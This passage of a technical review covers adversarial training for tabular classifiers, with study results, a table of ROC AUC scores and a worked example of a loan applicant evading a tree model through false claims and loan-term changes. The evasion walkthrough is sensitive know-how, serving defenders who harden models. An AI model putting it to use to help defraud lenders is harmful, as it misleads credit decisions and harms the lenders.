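Training on invalid examples clearly helped most of these networks, but calling it "sufficient" is too strong. VIME still misclassified 85% of the loans, and over 40% of the phishing addresses evaded the other two networks. The comparison was with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether valid examples would have worked better.

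*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studied text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. It found that training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

Training against a norm ball will probably give mixed results. It covers the valid records inside the ball but not those outside, and it sacrifices accuracy to defend against attacks that nobody can carry out.

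Robust training against a perturbation ball could even lead a tree model to favour the wrong feature. In the loan data, a radius of 0.1 lets past defaults change by 1 but does not let home ownership change at all. Training would therefore treat the split on past defaults as easy to cross and the split on ownership as safe. It would favour ownership, which the applicant can misstate for 500, over past defaults, which come from a bureau record she cannot edit.

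The closest test on trees is the Twitter study, whose equal-limit models were trained against an attacker with the wrong costs. This training still helped, since even the weakest of these models cost eight times as much to evade as the ordinary model. But the study did not enforce rules that link features, so it doesn't show how well training on invalid examples protects trees against valid attacks.

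*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026) shows how narrow the protection can be. The study used almost 400,000 peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club to train a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, with one-fifth of the training records altered. The attacker could change income, the debt-to-income ratio, two credit-card features, the loan's purpose and the postcode. The table gives the transformer's ROC AUC under three attacks: PGD, the gradient attack; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a decision; and salt-and-pepper noise, which moves random features to their extremes or swaps categories.

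| Training data | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all attacks mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

In one study, training on either PGD or salt-and-pepper noise did not improve resistance to the other. Training on a mix of the attacks gave the most balanced results. The study did not include tree models, and it only partly enforced feasibility. For example, it treated income and the debt-to-income ratio as separate features, although the ratio depends on income.

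The 0.976 is suspicious because it is higher than the score without an attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifted the defaulters' records by a fixed amount and the model learned to recognise the shift. A real attacker could submit the original record, so a competent attack should never make the model more accurate. Melo and colleagues built this principle into their search, which never keeps a change that makes a fraud easier to detect.

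### Guessing the attacker's budget wrongly

A defender has to choose an attacker budget before training, and the evidence on how much a wrong guess matters is mixed. It mattered little in TREANT, where forests trained for the largest budget performed almost equally well against weaker attackers, with a slight loss when there was no attack. Forests trained for much smaller budgets still came close to the best result against the strongest attacker.

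The card-fraud models depended more on the choice of limit. The model trained with a limit of 30 did better against small attacks than those trained with higher limits. Raising the limit from 65 to 82 made little difference, because both let the thief switch cards. Here, the kinds of action the training attack allowed seem to have mattered more than the exact limit.

Kireev and colleagues found larger risks with models that have gradients. When a model was trained against attackers with a budget of 10, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 still made a high profit. They also tested defenders who misjudge the attacker's goal. On the home-loan data, training against a fixed budget of 4,000 increased the profit of attackers who adjust their spending to the size of the loan. A fixed budget protects every record equally, although a large loan is worth far more to the attacker.

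Training against profit-seeking attackers, which gives each record its own budget, held up better than training against fixed-budget attackers when the guess about the attacker's objective was wrong. It also improved resistance to fixed-budget attackers. Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's objective is unknown. Their method does not work on trees, but the limits in Chen and colleagues' tree method can vary between records, so a lender could try wider limits for larger loans.

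### Attacking the hardened model afresh

Retraining changes the thresholds and leaf values, so an old evasion may fail while a new one works nearly as well. Suppose the lender retrains the loan model and Tree 1's threshold falls from 400 to 350, and nothing else changes. The applicant's old evasion, a loan of 12,000 with an instalment of 398.57, now scores +0.6, so the lender rejects it. A tester who only replayed the old record would report that the defence had worked.

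A new run of the solver would find that she can borrow 10,500 over 36 months instead. The instalment is 348.75, and with the same two false claims her score is again −0.3. Giving up 3,500 of the loan costs 175 and the claims cost 650, so the defence has raised the price of evasion by 75, to 825. It stops an applicant with a budget of 800 but not one with 1,000.

The new test should also cover attackers that the training did not target. Chen and colleagues cite a result from Kantchelian and colleagues, whose adversarial boosting made a model harder to evade by changing a few features but easier to evade with small changes to many. For the loan model, the tester should rerun the solver under the other plausible prices, including one where a longer term costs the applicant nothing. At that price, the applicant could keep the full 14,000 over 60 months, with an instalment of 311.42, and the retrained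 model would still accept her for 650.
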